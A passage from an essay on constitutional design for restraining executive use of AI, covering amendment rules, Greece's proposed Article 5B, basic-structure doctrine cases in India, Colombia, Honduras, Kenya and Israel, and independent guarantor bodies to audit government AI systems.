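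Somebody has to decide which tier a change belongs to, and they can get it wrong. California distinguishes an "amendment", which citizens can put on the ballot by petition, from a more fundamental "revision", which two-thirds of the legislature must approve first. (The proposed amendment on AI and lawmaking would go through the legislature anyway.) The state's Supreme Court is more likely to find a revision when a change affects the structure of government and many separate provisions. In 2009 it therefore allowed a popular initiative that ended same-sex marriage. Dixon and Landau doubt that this approach makes sense, because popular initiatives are meant to check politicians and seem no more suspect when they change the structure of government than when they remove rights. Under the court's approach, citizens could probably use a petition to remove a right against automated profiling, but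 a petition to abolish judicial approval of bulk audits might be rejected as a revision.

A constitution can avoid some of this uncertainty by naming the protected articles. The ban on political audits and the judge's power to stop one could go in the upper tier. Testing standards and the daily limit on files a reviewer may approve could go in the lower tier or in a statute.

### Greece's proposed Article 5B

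Greece is the clearest current example of a government trying to add an AI provision to a constitution that is hard to amend. Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis announced a broad constitutional revision in February 2026. Skai.gr's *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση* (2026) gives the Greek text of a new Article 5B that his party, New Democracy, has proposed. In translation, AI "must serve the freedom of the individual and the prosperity of society", so that its risks are reduced and its advantages used.

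Article 110 of the constitution divides a revision between two parliaments. At least 50 members must propose it, according to the English text in Ellada24, and parliament then votes twice, at least a month apart. After an election, the next parliament settles the wording in its first session. Proto Thema's *Step by step constitutional revision in Greece* (2026) sets out how the first parliament's votes determine what the second one needs:

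| Votes in the first parliament, out of 300 | Votes needed in the next parliament |
|---|---|
| At least 180 in both votes | 151 |
| At least 151 in both votes, but fewer than 180 in either | 180 |
| Fewer than 151 in either vote | The proposal fails |

One of the two parliaments must reach three-fifths, and the other can act by a bare majority. This gives an opposition party a good reason to withhold its votes even from a clause it likes, because if it helps the government reach 180 votes now, whoever wins 151 seats at the next election can write the final text alone. Proto Thema reports that New Democracy passed several of its proposals with only 158 votes in the 2019 revision.

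Parliament first voted on Article 5B on 27 July 2026, with 161 members in favour, 94 against and 39 voting "present". The second vote, on 16 September, was 161 to 95, with 37 voting "present". After the July vote, News.gr's *Στην επόμενη Βουλή θα κριθεί η τύχη της Αναθεώρησης του Συντάγματος* (2026) reported that the opposition parties had refused to consent to anything in this parliament. No provision in the package reached 180 votes in September, so Article 5B needs 180 after the election, which is due by mid-2027.

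A vote of "present" meant that a member declined to take a position for now. Skai.gr sees some prospect of agreement on at least 15 provisions that drew 36 to 40 such votes. Article 5B drew 37. If the next parliament had the same members, the government would need to win over 19 of those 37. The election may change the numbers completely. It may also produce a parliament that cannot form a government and has to dissolve almost at once. Some constitutional scholars think such a "one-day parliament" would end the revision, because Article 110 requires the next parliament to decide in its first session.

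Mareta (2026), in *Greece is revising its constitution*, criticises the revision as a whole, arguing that it writes the governing party's programme into the constitution. Every other party rejected it, and New Democracy relied partly on independents, some of them from the far right. The charge of partisanship is fair for the votes so far, but Article 110 limits the damage because, with 161 votes, the government cannot finish the revision without help from people who did not support it this time.

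The clause is also vague. It places a duty on AI, which cannot appear in court, and does not mention ministers or agencies. If donors used it to challenge an audit, they could invoke the freedom of the individual, and the government could answer that collecting unpaid tax serves the prosperity of society. A future government that wanted to use AI against its opponents might therefore not bother to repeal Article 5B.

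The best defence of the wording is that it is provisional and deliberately general. Ψαράκη (2026), in *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση*, lists it among the proposed directions for the revision, and the next parliament will determine the content. New Democracy also wants to remove details from the articles on free expression because it considers them unsuited to a constitution. By the same reasoning, the rules on AI belong in statutes. That would keep them up to date, but the governing majority would write them and could repeal them.

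New Democracy's proposal to abolish permanent tenure for civil servants, part of the same package, may matter more for the separation of powers. The party presents it as a measure against corruption, but Mareta warns that governments could then persecute officials for their political beliefs. If both proposals pass, Greece will have a general principle about AI but fewer officials who can safely refuse to misuse it.

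### Article V and the judges

The US Constitution is very hard to amend. Under Article V, an amendment normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states (38 of 50). The last one was ratified in 1992. Rozenshtein calls an amendment on AI unrealistic because the parties are so polarised. He would rather see courts reinterpret the existing text, and suggests three ways they could do so.

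Courts could hold that Congress may regulate the executive's AI, though *Slaughter* has made that less likely. They could also apply the non-delegation doctrine, which limits how far Congress may hand its lawmaking power to the executive, and require Congress to set clear standards before an agency deploys AI. An agency's general power to audit might then not be enough to let it use software to choose whom to audit. But the Supreme Court has hardly used the doctrine since 1935, and a Congress loyal to the president could satisfy it by writing standards that suited him.

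The third possibility would help the donors most. The Constitution forbids the government from taking life, liberty or property without due process of law, and courts could interpret this to require transparent algorithms and meaningful human oversight. A donor who received a tax demand could then insist on learning how the agency had selected her, though she would still need to sue, and the audit would be over by then.

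Five of the nine justices are enough to reinterpret the Constitution or to reverse an earlier reinterpretation. In 1926 the Court affirmed the president's power to dismiss officials, and nine years later it limited that power in *Humphrey's Executor*. It upheld another limit in 1988, with only Justice Antonin Scalia dissenting, but by 2020, six years before *Slaughter*, his view had won a majority. No state legislature voted on any of these changes. A judicial rule on government AI might last as long as *Humphrey's Executor* did, which would be very useful, but a president could also undo it by filling a few vacancies.

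Executives can ask for reinterpretation too. President Daniel Ortega of Nicaragua tried in 2009 to amend the constitution so he could stay in office longer. When the legislature refused, he asked the Supreme Court to set the term limit aside. Dixon and Landau report that the panel met at night, with pro-government judges in place of three of its six members, and ruled for Ortega. They use the case to show that making amendment too hard can shift the pressure onto judges. In a country with weak courts, a rigid AI clause could therefore lead the executive to take over the court that interprets it.

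### Does the amendment rule make much difference?

Researchers disagree about how much formal rules affect how often countries amend their constitutions. One ranking, described in *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?*, places the German and Japanese constitutions level with that of the United States, among the hardest to amend. Yet Germany has amended its Basic Law more than 60 times since 1949, while Japan did not amend its 1946 constitution once in its first 75 years.

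In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), Tom Ginsburg and James Melton compared the effect of formal amendment rules with that of "amendment culture", the shared attitudes about whether amending a constitution is desirable. They had no survey of those attitudes across countries, so they measured culture by how often each country had amended its previous constitution. That measure predicted the rate of amendment better than the choice of amendment rule did.

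Their measure has a serious weakness. Countries often keep much the same amendment rule when they adopt a new constitution, so the earlier rate may reflect the old rule as well as the culture. The United States scores zero because nobody amended its first constitution, the Articles of Confederation. But the Articles required every state to agree to an amendment, which probably explains the zero better than American attitudes do. Dixon and Landau also cite studies in which the size of the required legislative majority does affect whether amendments succeed. A drafter should expect the threshold to matter, but should not assume that one copied from another country will work the same way.

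In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) tried to identify every constitution of every independent state from 1789 to 2006. Of the 792 they counted, 518 had been replaced, 82 had been formally suspended and 192 were still in force. They estimated that more than half of constitutions do not reach the age of 20. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, gives a median lifespan of 19 years. According to an extract in I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), constitutions are most likely to end at about age 15, when some 27 in every 1,000 do so in a year.

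Given these figures, a drafter should worry about the government replacing the whole constitution, which would remove even an AI clause that nobody can amend. Legislators' opposition kept Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela from getting the amendments they wanted, so each oversaw the adoption of a new constitution, in 1993 and 1999 respectively.

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton find that a flexible amendment procedure and wide public involvement in adoption help a constitution survive. The best level of flexibility depends on circumstances, and they expect a rigid text to perform badly where technology changes quickly. In *What Makes Constitutions Endure?* (2009), they treat the US Constitution as an exception because it has lasted despite being hard to amend. Dixon and Landau read the larger body of research as favouring moderate difficulty, since both very easy and very hard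 procedures seem to make replacing the constitution more likely.

This is good evidence about survival, but survival is a doubtful measure of success for a constitution that is supposed to restrain an executive. Elkins and colleagues theorize that a flexible constitution lasts partly because a leader who wants to exceed its limits can amend them instead of discarding the document. If a president's party repealed the ban on political audits by the correct procedure, the study's data would count the constitution as amended but surviving, even though the donors had lost their protection. The findings therefore support flexibility for most of a constitution, but they are much weaker evidence about the few provisions that an ambitious executive would most like to change.

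### What to entrench

Technical definitions are a poor fit for provisions that are very hard to amend. Germany's constitution of 1871 devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railways and the telegraph. Chile's clause on brain activity is only five years old and is already poorly suited to software that infers people's opinions from their messages. A constitutional definition of AI based on computing power or training method could become obsolete even sooner.

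Purposes last longer, but Article 5B shows how little a purpose may restrain anyone by itself. Powers and procedures can be both durable and precise. Dixon and Landau point out that presidential term limits are hard for a court to interpret away because they are so specific. A president who has served two terms of four years cannot easily argue that he has served one. An AI provision could be equally specific about people, votes and days while leaving the technology open. For example:

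- No public authority may select people for investigation because of their lawful political activity, whatever method it uses.
- An order that affects more than 1,000 named people takes effect 14 days after the authority has notified them and a court, unless a judge allows it to take effect sooner.

Neither rule mentions AI, so neither depends on a definition of it. Both would apply to the donor audit. The second would slow down some harmless work, such as sending routine tax bills, so the drafters would need to write exceptions. The number 1,000 may also prove wrong, and an agency could split one order into ten smaller ones. The legislature should therefore be able to lower the number by ordinary statute, but raising it should require the full amendment procedure.

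Other rules need a definition of AI, such as a constitutional rule that gives a parliamentary committee access to every AI system a ministry uses. A statute can supply the definition and be updated as technology changes, but a government could then escape scrutiny by narrowing the definition to exclude its own system. The constitution could let an ordinary majority widen the definition at any time but delay any narrowing until after the next election. This would sometimes delay a sensible change, and ministries would have to give the committee access to ordinary software such as spreadsheets for a few years.

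## Provisions that no amendment may remove

A party with enough seats can meet any amendment threshold, so some constitutions contain unamendable provisions, also called eternity clauses, which the ordinary amendment procedure cannot remove. *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability* (Roznai, 2017) reports that 17 percent of the constitutions written between 1789 and 1944 had such provisions, compared with 53 percent of those written between 1989 and 2013.

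Under the basic-structure doctrine, which judges developed, the power to amend a constitution does not include the power to destroy its essential features, even where the text states no such limit. Judges decide case by case which features to protect, whereas the drafters of an unamendable provision decide in advance. Bhatia (2025), in *The hydra and the sword*, notes that judges prefer to keep their lists of basic features open. This makes the doctrine unpredictable, but it also lets judges apply an old principle to a technology that no drafter foresaw.

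### Germany's Article 79(3)

A two-thirds majority in each chamber of Germany's parliament can amend most of the Basic Law. In the Constitute Project's English translation, *Germany 1949 (rev. 2014)*, Article 79(3) prohibits amendments that affect the division of the country into states, the states' participation in principle in making federal law, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 protects human dignity. Article 20 makes Germany a democracy, assigns state authority to separate legislative, executive and judicial bodies, and binds the executive and the courts to the law.

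Germany's legislators may not remove the separation of powers by amendment, but they have more freedom to change the articles that put it into practice. Article 92 gives judicial power to judges, but neither it nor Article 33(4), the rule on public servants, is itself protected from amendment. Parliament could amend both to let software make some decisions, and the Federal Constitutional Court would then have to decide whether the change violated the principles of Article 1 or 20.

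The court has interpreted those principles narrowly. In 1970 it upheld, by five votes to three, an amendment that allowed secret surveillance of communications without later notice and let a body appointed by parliament replace the courts in reviewing it. *From an unconstitutional constitutional amendment to an unconstitutional constitution?* (Landau, Dixon and Roznai, 2019) notes that the court has never declared a constitutional provision unconstitutional. Perhaps Article 79(3) deters people from proposing bad amendments, but the surveillance case suggests that the judges also give parliament wide discretion.

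### *Kesavananda Bharati* and its successors

India's constitution has no such clause. In 1970 Kesavananda Bharati, the head of a Hindu monastery in Kerala, challenged a land-reform law that threatened the monastery's property. While his case was pending, Parliament amended the constitution to overcome rulings that had protected landowners. The 24th Amendment confirmed that Parliament could amend any part of the constitution, including fundamental rights. The 25th limited judicial review of compensation and of some laws that redistributed property. The 29th added Kerala's land laws to the Ninth Schedule, a list of statutes that courts could not strike down for violating fundamental rights.

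According to The Quint, the Supreme Court decided the case on 24 April 1973 by seven votes to six. The majority held that Parliament may amend any article, even one that protects a fundamental right, but may not alter the constitution's basic structure. The court rejected most of Bharati's challenge, striking down only a clause in the 25th Amendment that stopped judges from asking whether a law served the purpose the legislature claimed. The majority judges never agreed on a full list of basic features, though Chief Justice S. M. Sikri's list included democracy, federalism and the separation of powers.

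The doctrine restrained an executive two years later. A court had annulled Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's election to Parliament, and while her appeal was pending, Parliament passed an amendment that barred every court from reviewing the prime minister's election. The Supreme Court struck down the key clause but upheld her election on other grounds. In 1980 it struck down another amendment, which had declared Parliament's amending power unlimited. In 2007 a nine-judge bench held that even laws in the Ninth Schedule could be challenged under the doctrine if Parliament had added them after the 1973 judgment.

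A 2015 ruling is harder to defend as protection against the executive. The court voted four to one to strike down an amendment that transferred control over senior judicial appointments from judges to a new commission that included the law minister. The majority said the amendment threatened judicial independence, but the judges were also ruling on their own power.

### Roznai's theory and the democratic objection

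Roznai argues that an amendment can be unconstitutional, even though it has the same legal rank as the rest of the constitution and a later rule normally prevails over an earlier one of equal rank. In his account, the people hold the primary constituent power, the power to make a constitution. Through the constitution they delegate a secondary power, the power to amend it, to a legislature or some other body, which acts as their trustee. That body must respect any limits in the text, and even if the text states none, it may only alter the constitution, not replace it. Roznai compares the two powers to constructing a building and altering it.

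Critics object that unamendable provisions let judges and earlier generations overrule living majorities. The political scientist Gary Jacobsohn, whom Landau and colleagues cite, says that letting judges strike down amendments raises the problem of unelected judges overruling majorities in its "most extreme" form. When judges strike down a statute, the legislature can usually respond by amending the constitution, but if they strike down the amendment too, the majority has no constitutional remedy left.

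Roznai replies that the limit binds politicians and leaves the people free to make a new constitution. This is a good answer in principle, but it offers little to a peaceful majority if the constitution has no procedure for replacing it. The theory also assumes that the people delegated the power to amend, yet Roznai mentions that outside forces imposed or shaped some constitutions, including Germany's and Japan's after 1945.

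Bhatia describes a more practical defence of unamendable provisions, which is that parliamentary majorities have used temporary power to rewrite constitutions and keep themselves in office. This defence does not depend on who delegated power to whom, but it holds only if judges are more willing than legislators to protect the constitution, and judges' record varies a great deal between countries.

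### Colombia and Honduras: presidents and term limits

In 2005 Colombia's Constitutional Court accepted an amendment that allowed a president one re-election, and Álvaro Uribe won a second term the next year. His supporters then collected signatures for a referendum to allow him a third. On 26 February 2010 the court voted seven to two to strike down the law calling that referendum, according to JURIST's *Colombia constitutional court strikes down Uribe third term referendum law* (2010).

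*Comunicado No. 9* (2010) explains why Colombia's Constitutional Court struck down a law calling a referendum on a third term for President Uribe. Most of the grounds were procedural. The campaign had spent more than six times the legal limit and accepted individual donations almost thirty times the legal maximum. Citizens had signed a text that would have made Uribe sit out a term, but a Senate committee changed it so that he could run again immediately. The court also held that the law violated structural principles that no amendment may remove, among them the separation of powers and regular changes of president. A president who stays for twelve years has far more chance to choose the people who are supposed to check him.

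Uribe was still very popular, but he said he would respect the ruling, as AS/COA's *Colombian Court Blocks Third Term for Uribe* reports, and he left office that August. The case is good evidence that a court can stop a popular president, but weaker evidence for the doctrine itself, because the procedural violations would probably have been enough on their own.

Honduras's 1982 constitution was much stricter. Article 239 limited presidents to one four-year term and removed from office anyone who tried to change the limit, and Article 374 made the limit unamendable. In 2009 President Manuel Zelaya defied court orders by pressing ahead with a vote on whether to call a constituent assembly. Soldiers flew him to Costa Rica, and Congress used Article 239 to justify his removal. Landau (2015), in *Honduras*, concludes that both sides violated the constitution.

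In late 2012 Congress replaced four of the five judges in the Supreme Court's Constitutional Chamber, a move Landau also considers illegal. On 22 April 2015 the new chamber set the term limit aside. The judgment was unanimous, according to *The Honduran Supreme Court Renders Inapplicable Unamendable Constitutional Provisions* (Marsteintredet, 2015). The judges held that the limit violated voters' freedom of choice and freedom of speech, and that the country no longer needed it.

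The ruling removed a restraint on the executive, so the executive had nothing to comply with. Legislators from the governing National Party had brought the case together with a former president. As ConstitutionNet reported, President Juan Orlando Hernández, from the same party, sought a second term in November 2017, and he won. Landau calls the court's reasoning strikingly weak. Judges developed the doctrine to protect an original constitution from later amendments, but the Honduran judges used similar ideas to remove part of the original.

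### Kenya and Israel: how hard the constitution is to amend

After Kenya's disputed 2017 election, President Uhuru Kenyatta and his rival Raila Odinga reconciled and launched the Building Bridges Initiative, which proposed 74 constitutional amendments. Many Kenyans believed that one purpose was to expand the executive so that the two men could share power. Kenya's constitution already has two tiers of provisions, and changes to the higher tier, which covers ten protected matters, need a referendum. Citizens may propose amendments by collecting a million signatures, and the initiative's sponsors used that route.

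Kenya's High Court adopted an unusual version of the basic-structure doctrine. It held that Kenyans could change anything in their constitution, but that changing its basic structure required the same steps they had used to make it: civic education, public participation, debate in a constituent assembly and a referendum. This gives the people a procedure for such changes, which Roznai's theory lacks. It also means that judges, whose office the constitution created, would write the procedure for replacing that constitution.

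On 31 March 2022, Kenya's Supreme Court rejected the basic structure doctrine by six votes to one. The majority thought the existing amendment rules gave enough protection (JURIST, *Kenya Supreme Court invalidates constitutional amendment bill*, 2022). In *Basic Structure and Tiered Amendment Processes*, Bhatia (2022) welcomed the idea that such rules shift some of the responsibility for protecting a constitution from judges to the people. His later article adds that five of the seven judges still distinguished amending the constitution from repealing it, so a future court could revive the doctrine.

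The amendments failed anyway. All three courts that heard the case held that a president may not start a popular initiative, because the constitution gives that route to ordinary citizens. The proposals never went to a referendum, and Kenyatta left office that September at the end of his second term. A fairly narrow rule about who may propose an amendment stopped an executive without the judges having to define the constitution's essence.

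Israel has the opposite problem, because its constitutional rules are very easy to change. It has 13 basic laws instead of a complete constitution, and the Knesset, its parliament, passes them by the same procedure as ordinary statutes. In July 2023 the governing coalition amended one of them to stop courts from reviewing whether decisions by the government or its ministers were reasonable.

The Supreme Court ruled on 1 January 2024, with all 15 judges sitting together for the first time. Twelve held that the court may strike down a basic law in extreme cases, and eight struck down this one. *The HCJ Strikes Back* (Cohen and Shany, 2024) explains that the majority found serious harm to the separation of powers and the rule of law. The law would have left ministers with a legal duty to act reasonably that no court could enforce. Justice David Mintz, one of two judges who rejected the court's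 power entirely, called the majority's doctrine "something out of nothing" (The Times of Israel, *Justice Mintz for minority alleges ruling undermines basic democratic principles*). Esther Hayut, who wrote the leading opinion, suggested that the court might reconsider its power if basic laws became much harder to amend. Her suggestion and the Kenyan ruling both imply that judges have less reason to veto amendments when politicians cannot pass them alone.

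The Israeli government has complied grudgingly. PBS's *Netanyahu government defies court raising constitutional crisis fears as election nears* confirms that the attempt to abolish review for reasonableness failed. But in January 2026 coalition leaders prepared a Knesset declaration that would treat the Supreme Court's ruling on the matter as void (Ynet's *Coalition to declare Supreme Court ruling on 'reasonableness clause' null and void*). In July, Eichner (2026) reported in *Israel spirals into unprecendented constitutional crisis* that ministers had voted unanimously not to recognise the actions of a broadcasting council that the court had restored in a separate case. The cabinet secretary insisted that this was fierce criticism, not a call to disobey (Globes' *Judges*, 2026). By November a new parliamentary majority was advancing bills to repeal the previous government's judicial laws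 (The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's Knesset advances bills repealing Netanyahu’s judicial overhaul laws*).

### An amendment that gives decisions to AI

Suppose a governing party has enough votes to add this article to a constitution: "An AI system operated by the finance ministry shall decide all appeals against tax demands, and its decisions are final." A donor caught in the political audit would then have to appeal to the ministry that had audited her. The argument for striking the article down has five premises:

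1. The people delegated the power to amend the constitution, and that power does not include replacing it.
2. An amendment that removes a basic feature replaces the constitution.
3. The separation of powers is a basic feature.
4. Powers are separate only if whoever decides a dispute with the executive can rule against it.
5. A system that the executive trains, instructs and can switch off cannot be relied on to do that.

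Roznai argues for the first two premises, and the Indian, Colombian and Israeli courts have accepted versions of them. Judges in Colombia and Israel have also applied the third. The fourth and fifth are a reconstruction that extends this reasoning to AI, since Roznai's theory and the judgments are not about AI.

A referendum would weaken the first premise. If 70 percent of voters approved the tax article, judges could hardly say that politicians had exceeded what the people allowed. Judges could still examine how the government ran the campaign, as the Colombian judges did, or demand deeper public participation, as Kenya's High Court did.

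The second premise leaves judges to decide how much damage justifies striking down an amendment. In Israel, Justice Yechiel Kasher accepted that courts could review basic laws but thought the 2023 amendment fell far short of the threshold, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *What Was the Supreme Court’s Ruling*. Colombia's court allowed a second presidential term but prohibited a third. A government could exploit such a threshold by passing a series of amendments that move parking fines to its AI system first, then tax appeals two years later, then deportations. Each amendment might look too small to strike down, so judges would have to consider it together with the earlier ones.

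The last two premises are open to the objection that human judges can also depend on the executive, as in the Honduran chamber. A system that an independent court trained and controlled might rule against a ministry more readily than judges whom the president's party had just appointed. The argument therefore concerns who controls the decision-maker and does not establish that the decision-maker must be human. It gives no grounds for striking down an amendment that lets courts use their own system to decide parking fines, with an appeal to a judge. Striking down that amendment would require an argument from human dignity, which Germany's Article 1 protects, and scholars disagree about whether dignity requires a human decision.

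The argument is also weaker against an amendment that lets AI make the executive's decisions. If software decides which roads to repair, no power moves from one branch to another. Such an amendment would damage the separation of powers only if it also made the executive harder to check, for example by declaring that no minister is answerable for what the system does.

The tax article comes closest to the amendment the Israeli court struck down. Tax law would still bind the ministry, but only the ministry's own system could decide whether the ministry had broken it. A court that accepts the basic-structure doctrine would have good reason to strike the article down. A Kenyan court would probably first check whether the government had followed the amendment procedure.

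### Orders, contracts and new constitutions

A government rarely needs an amendment to use AI. Slovakia's tax authority needed only a management decision to start scoring businesses. A finance ministry could buy a system under an ordinary contract, keep a human official in charge of tax appeals and have that official approve whatever the system recommends. The constitution's text would not change, so a rule against improper amendments would not apply. Judges could still review the arrangement under ordinary constitutional law, as the Slovak court did.

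The doctrine is more likely to matter after a court has ruled against the government. India's Parliament passed several of its disputed amendments in response to court rulings it disliked. If a court struck down the ministry's arrangement, the government's obvious next move would be to amend the constitution, and the doctrine could then prevent the amendment from reversing the ruling.

A government can also replace the whole constitution, as Kazakhstan's did in 2026. Roznai accepts this because, in his theory, no clause can bind the people's power to make a new constitution. But a president can claim to be acting for the people. Landau and colleagues note that replacing the constitution is the second most common way leaders try to outstay a term limit, after amending the limit. The Kenyan High Court's four steps would help a little by requiring a real public debate, but only while judges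 willing to insist on them remained in office.

### Locking in a mistake

Drafters can make the wrong rule permanent. Portugal's 1976 constitution made collective ownership of the means of production unamendable. In 1989 Portugal removed it by amending the clause that protected it, and nobody asked the courts to review the change. In 1861 the US Congress proposed the Corwin Amendment, which would have permanently prevented Congress from abolishing slavery, but too few states ratified it.

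A rule about AI could become outdated much faster. Suppose an unamendable article prohibited any software from disconnecting part of the power grid without a minister's signature. That might seem prudent at first, but a few years later an attack could spread through the grid in three minutes. The government would have to accept the damage, break the constitution or replace it. Breaking it once, even for a good reason, would make the next violation easier to excuse. The Honduran judges made a related point by citing a truth commission's finding that the unamendable term limit may have contributed to the 2009 crisis.

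Roznai's theory would make some mistakes easier to correct. He argues that an amendment cannot make itself unamendable, because one use of the delegated amending power cannot bind the next. On this view, a country that added the grid rule to its existing constitution could later repeal it, and only a new constitution could make such a rule fully unamendable. The same reasoning would let a hostile government repeal a good AI safeguard, unless judges thought the safeguard protected a basic feature already in the constitution.

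The Portuguese method is to repeal the protective clause first and the protected rule second. Roznai would not allow this for provisions in an original constitution. He regards it as a fraud on the constitution, even where the clause doesn't expressly protect itself. Drafters could instead give the protective clause an expiry date. France's 1791 constitution, for example, barred amendments for ten years, though the monarchy it established fell within a year.

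A permanent rule that does not mention technology carries less risk. A constitution could say, for example, that "no amendment may deprive a person of access to a court that the executive does not control." This rule would block the tax article, but it would let courts adopt better software and would not affect the grid. Judges would still have to decide whether a court is free of executive control when a ministry supplies the court's AI system and can change it with an update.

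## Independent constitutional bodies that check the executive's use of AI

A court that uses the finance ministry's software to decide tax appeals is free of executive control only if someone outside the ministry can examine each software update. Few courts employ engineers who could do that. Many recent constitutions assign oversight of this kind to permanent bodies outside the three branches, such as auditors, electoral commissions and human rights commissions. Drafters could create a similar body to oversee the government's use of AI.

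### Guarantor institutions

Tarunabh Khaitan, a law professor at Oxford, calls many of these bodies guarantor institutions. Khaitan defines one as a constitutional body that exists to give a credible and lasting guarantee of one constitutional rule that will not enforce itself. A rule needs a guarantor if powerful people have a reason and the means to frustrate it. The rule that elections must be fair needs one because the governing party may prefer an unfair election, but the rule that a majority vote passes a bill does not, because the majority will insist on it.

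Courts also protect such rules, but mainly by issuing orders that other officials must carry out. A judge can order a recount, whereas an electoral commission has its own staff to run polling stations and count votes. Courts must also wait for someone to bring a case, while the commission's main job is to prevent the breach. Ordinary regulators have staff and can act early, but they usually exist by statute, so a government with a legislative majority can abolish them. The constitution protects both a guarantor and the rule it guards.

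The idea predates its name. Ackerman's *The New Separation of Powers* (2000) proposed an "integrity branch" to investigate corruption, because he did not expect elected politicians to take the job seriously. He wanted the constitution to guarantee the branch a fixed minimum share of government revenue, and its members very high salaries and a career in which they would never have to work for people they had investigated. He also suggested that the branch might investigate the use of tax authorities against political opponents, as in the donor audit. But he warned that a wider remit would make the branch more disruptive and a more tempting target.

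In *Institutions Protecting Constitutional Democracy*, Tushnet (2020) justifies these bodies by pointing to conflicts of interest. In the donor audit, for example, the president benefits from the abuse and also commands the agency that would have to investigate it. Tushnet calls the new bodies a fourth branch because they do a distinct job that the other three cannot readily do. Khaitan leaves open whether they form a branch. Khaitan's category of guarantors is broader than Ackerman's integrity branch, which would look for wrongdoing by others, because guarantors also include bodies that carry out a constitutional task themselves, such as an independent statistics office.

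### When a watchdog's findings bind

*The New Fourth Branch* (Tushnet, 2021) starts from Chapter 9 of South Africa's constitution, which establishes several of these bodies. One is the Public Protector, who investigates misconduct in government. In March 2014 the then Public Protector, Thuli Madonsela, found that President Jacob Zuma had unduly benefited from state-funded building work at Nkandla, his private home. The work was supposed to improve security but included a swimming pool, a cattle enclosure and a chicken run. She told him to repay part of the cost. He did not, and the National Assembly, where his party had a majority, absolved him.

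Two opposition parties sued, and on 31 March 2016 the Constitutional Court ruled unanimously in their favour. The constitution gives the Public Protector power to "take appropriate remedial action". The judges held that such action can bind even the president unless a court sets it aside. Zuma repaid 7.8 million rand that September.

In *EFF v Speaker of the National Assembly* (2016), the Constitutional Court of South Africa, the country's highest court, also explained why the parties could bring the case directly to it. Only that court can decide whether a president has breached a constitutional duty specific to him. The duty to assist the Public Protector falls on every state body, so it was too general by itself to qualify. But Madonsela had directed her remedy at Zuma, which tied the duty to him personally. A dispute over an order that names the responsible official may therefore reach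 a final ruling much sooner, although here the judgment still came two years after the report.

*The powers of the South African public protector* argues that the judges ignored the constitution's text and history when they ruled that the public protector's remedies are binding.

Ten years later, the same court reached the opposite result for another Chapter 9 body, the Human Rights Commission. The case began in 2018, when people living on a farm in Mpumalanga complained that they could not freely use its borehole, according to the Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Post Judgment Media Summary* (2026). The commission investigated and issued directives. In April 2026 the judges held unanimously that the commission's directives are not binding. GroundUp's *Constitutional Court rules Human Rights Commission cannot issue binding directives* reports their reasoning that the commission's role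 is to cooperate rather than coerce. The commission's constitutional power to "take steps to secure appropriate redress" is therefore far weaker than the Public Protector's, despite the similar wording.

The commission can still ask a court to enforce its recommendations, according to the Parliament of South Africa's *Justice committee chairperson notes Constitutional Court judgment* (2026). Court enforcement could eventually restore a water supply, but it would come too late to stop a donor audit that ends the same day. If drafters want an AI watchdog to be able to stop a system, the constitution should state that the watchdog's orders take effect at once and remain in force until a court sets them aside.

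### What an AI guarantor could do

No one seems to have published a full constitutional clause for an independent body that checks the executive's use of AI. The closest proposal is Rozenshtein's independent inspector general for AI, with technical experts and clearance to examine classified systems. He presents it as an institutional reform, not a constitutional amendment, and warns that inspectors general can fall under the influence of the agencies they oversee.

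Some data-protection authorities already have constitutional status. Greece's constitution provides for one authority to protect personal data and another to protect the secrecy of communications. Article 35 of Portugal's constitution calls for an independent data-protection body, and the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires independent supervision of data-protection rules. These authorities could investigate the secret loyalty scores in the teachers' case. They would have less authority over a military system that handles little personal data, so an AI guarantor would need a wider remit.

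A guarantor would also need to know which systems exist. The US government already publishes an inventory of its AI uses, but the agencies compile it themselves. The EU's AI Act creates a register of high-risk systems, including many used by public authorities. Police and migration entries are hidden from the public, however, and the register does not cover systems used only for defence or national security. A guarantor could keep its own register, with a confidential part for secret systems. Denying legal effect to what uncertified AI agents produce would also discourage agencies from leaving systems out of the register.

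Inspectors should be able to arrive without notice, copy an AI system's instructions and logs, and test the system themselves. For example, they could give the tax agency's system 1,000 pairs of invented taxpayers who are identical except that one member of each pair gave money to the opposition. If the system chose 400 of the donors for audit but only 30 of the non-donors, the inspectors would have strong evidence of political targeting without opening a real tax return. But the agency might build its system to recognise a test, or officials might supply the list of targets separately, so the inspectors would also have to compare the test results with the demands the agency had sent.

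A power to suspend systems would let the guarantor act before the donor audit was over. It could halt the audit demands at noon and then have seven days to persuade a judge to extend the halt. Khaitan distinguishes words from physical capacity, and a suspension is only words if the agency alone can turn the system off, because officials may ignore the order. Engineers could instead give the guarantor control of a digital key that the system needs to send bulk demands. A broader switch, such as one that could stop pension payments to millions of people, would let an inspector do serious harm by mistake, so the constitution should limit immediate suspensions to actions that impose a burden.

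The guarantor should report to government and opposition legislators at the same time. Ackerman points out that Britain's Parliament has had a public accounts committee since 1861, chaired by a leading opposition member. A committee on AI could also have an opposition chair. Legislators would still decide which uses of AI to authorise. They could also require the guarantor to notify people whom a system had scored unlawfully, so that the teachers would learn why they had not been promoted.

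### Choosing the members

Long terms protect members from the president who appointed them, but that president may still appoint most of the body. Suppose a body has seven members on staggered seven-year terms, so one seat falls vacant each year. A president who makes every appointment fills four of the seven seats in a four-year term.

With nine members on nine-year terms, the same president fills only four seats in one term and eight in two. The larger body delays the president's majority from the fourth year to the fifth, and one early resignation would cancel that delay. To keep a two-term president below a majority by size alone, the body would need at least 16 members on 16-year terms, and the president would still choose half of them.

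Dividing the choice of members among branches helps more, provided that one party does not control them all. The table assumes a body of nine members with one vacancy a year, independent courts, and a president whose party controls the legislature. It also assumes that where several branches choose members, they take turns.

| Who fills the seats | Seats filled by the president's side after four years | After eight years |
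|---|---:|---:|
| The president | 4 | 8 |
| President, legislative majority and courts | 2 or 3 | 5 or 6 |
| President, legislative opposition and courts | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |

In the second row, the president's side has a majority after two terms, although the arrangement looks balanced. Letting the opposition fill the legislature's seats prevents this, but "the opposition" needs a definition. Otherwise, a president could sponsor a small, friendly party and let it make the choices.

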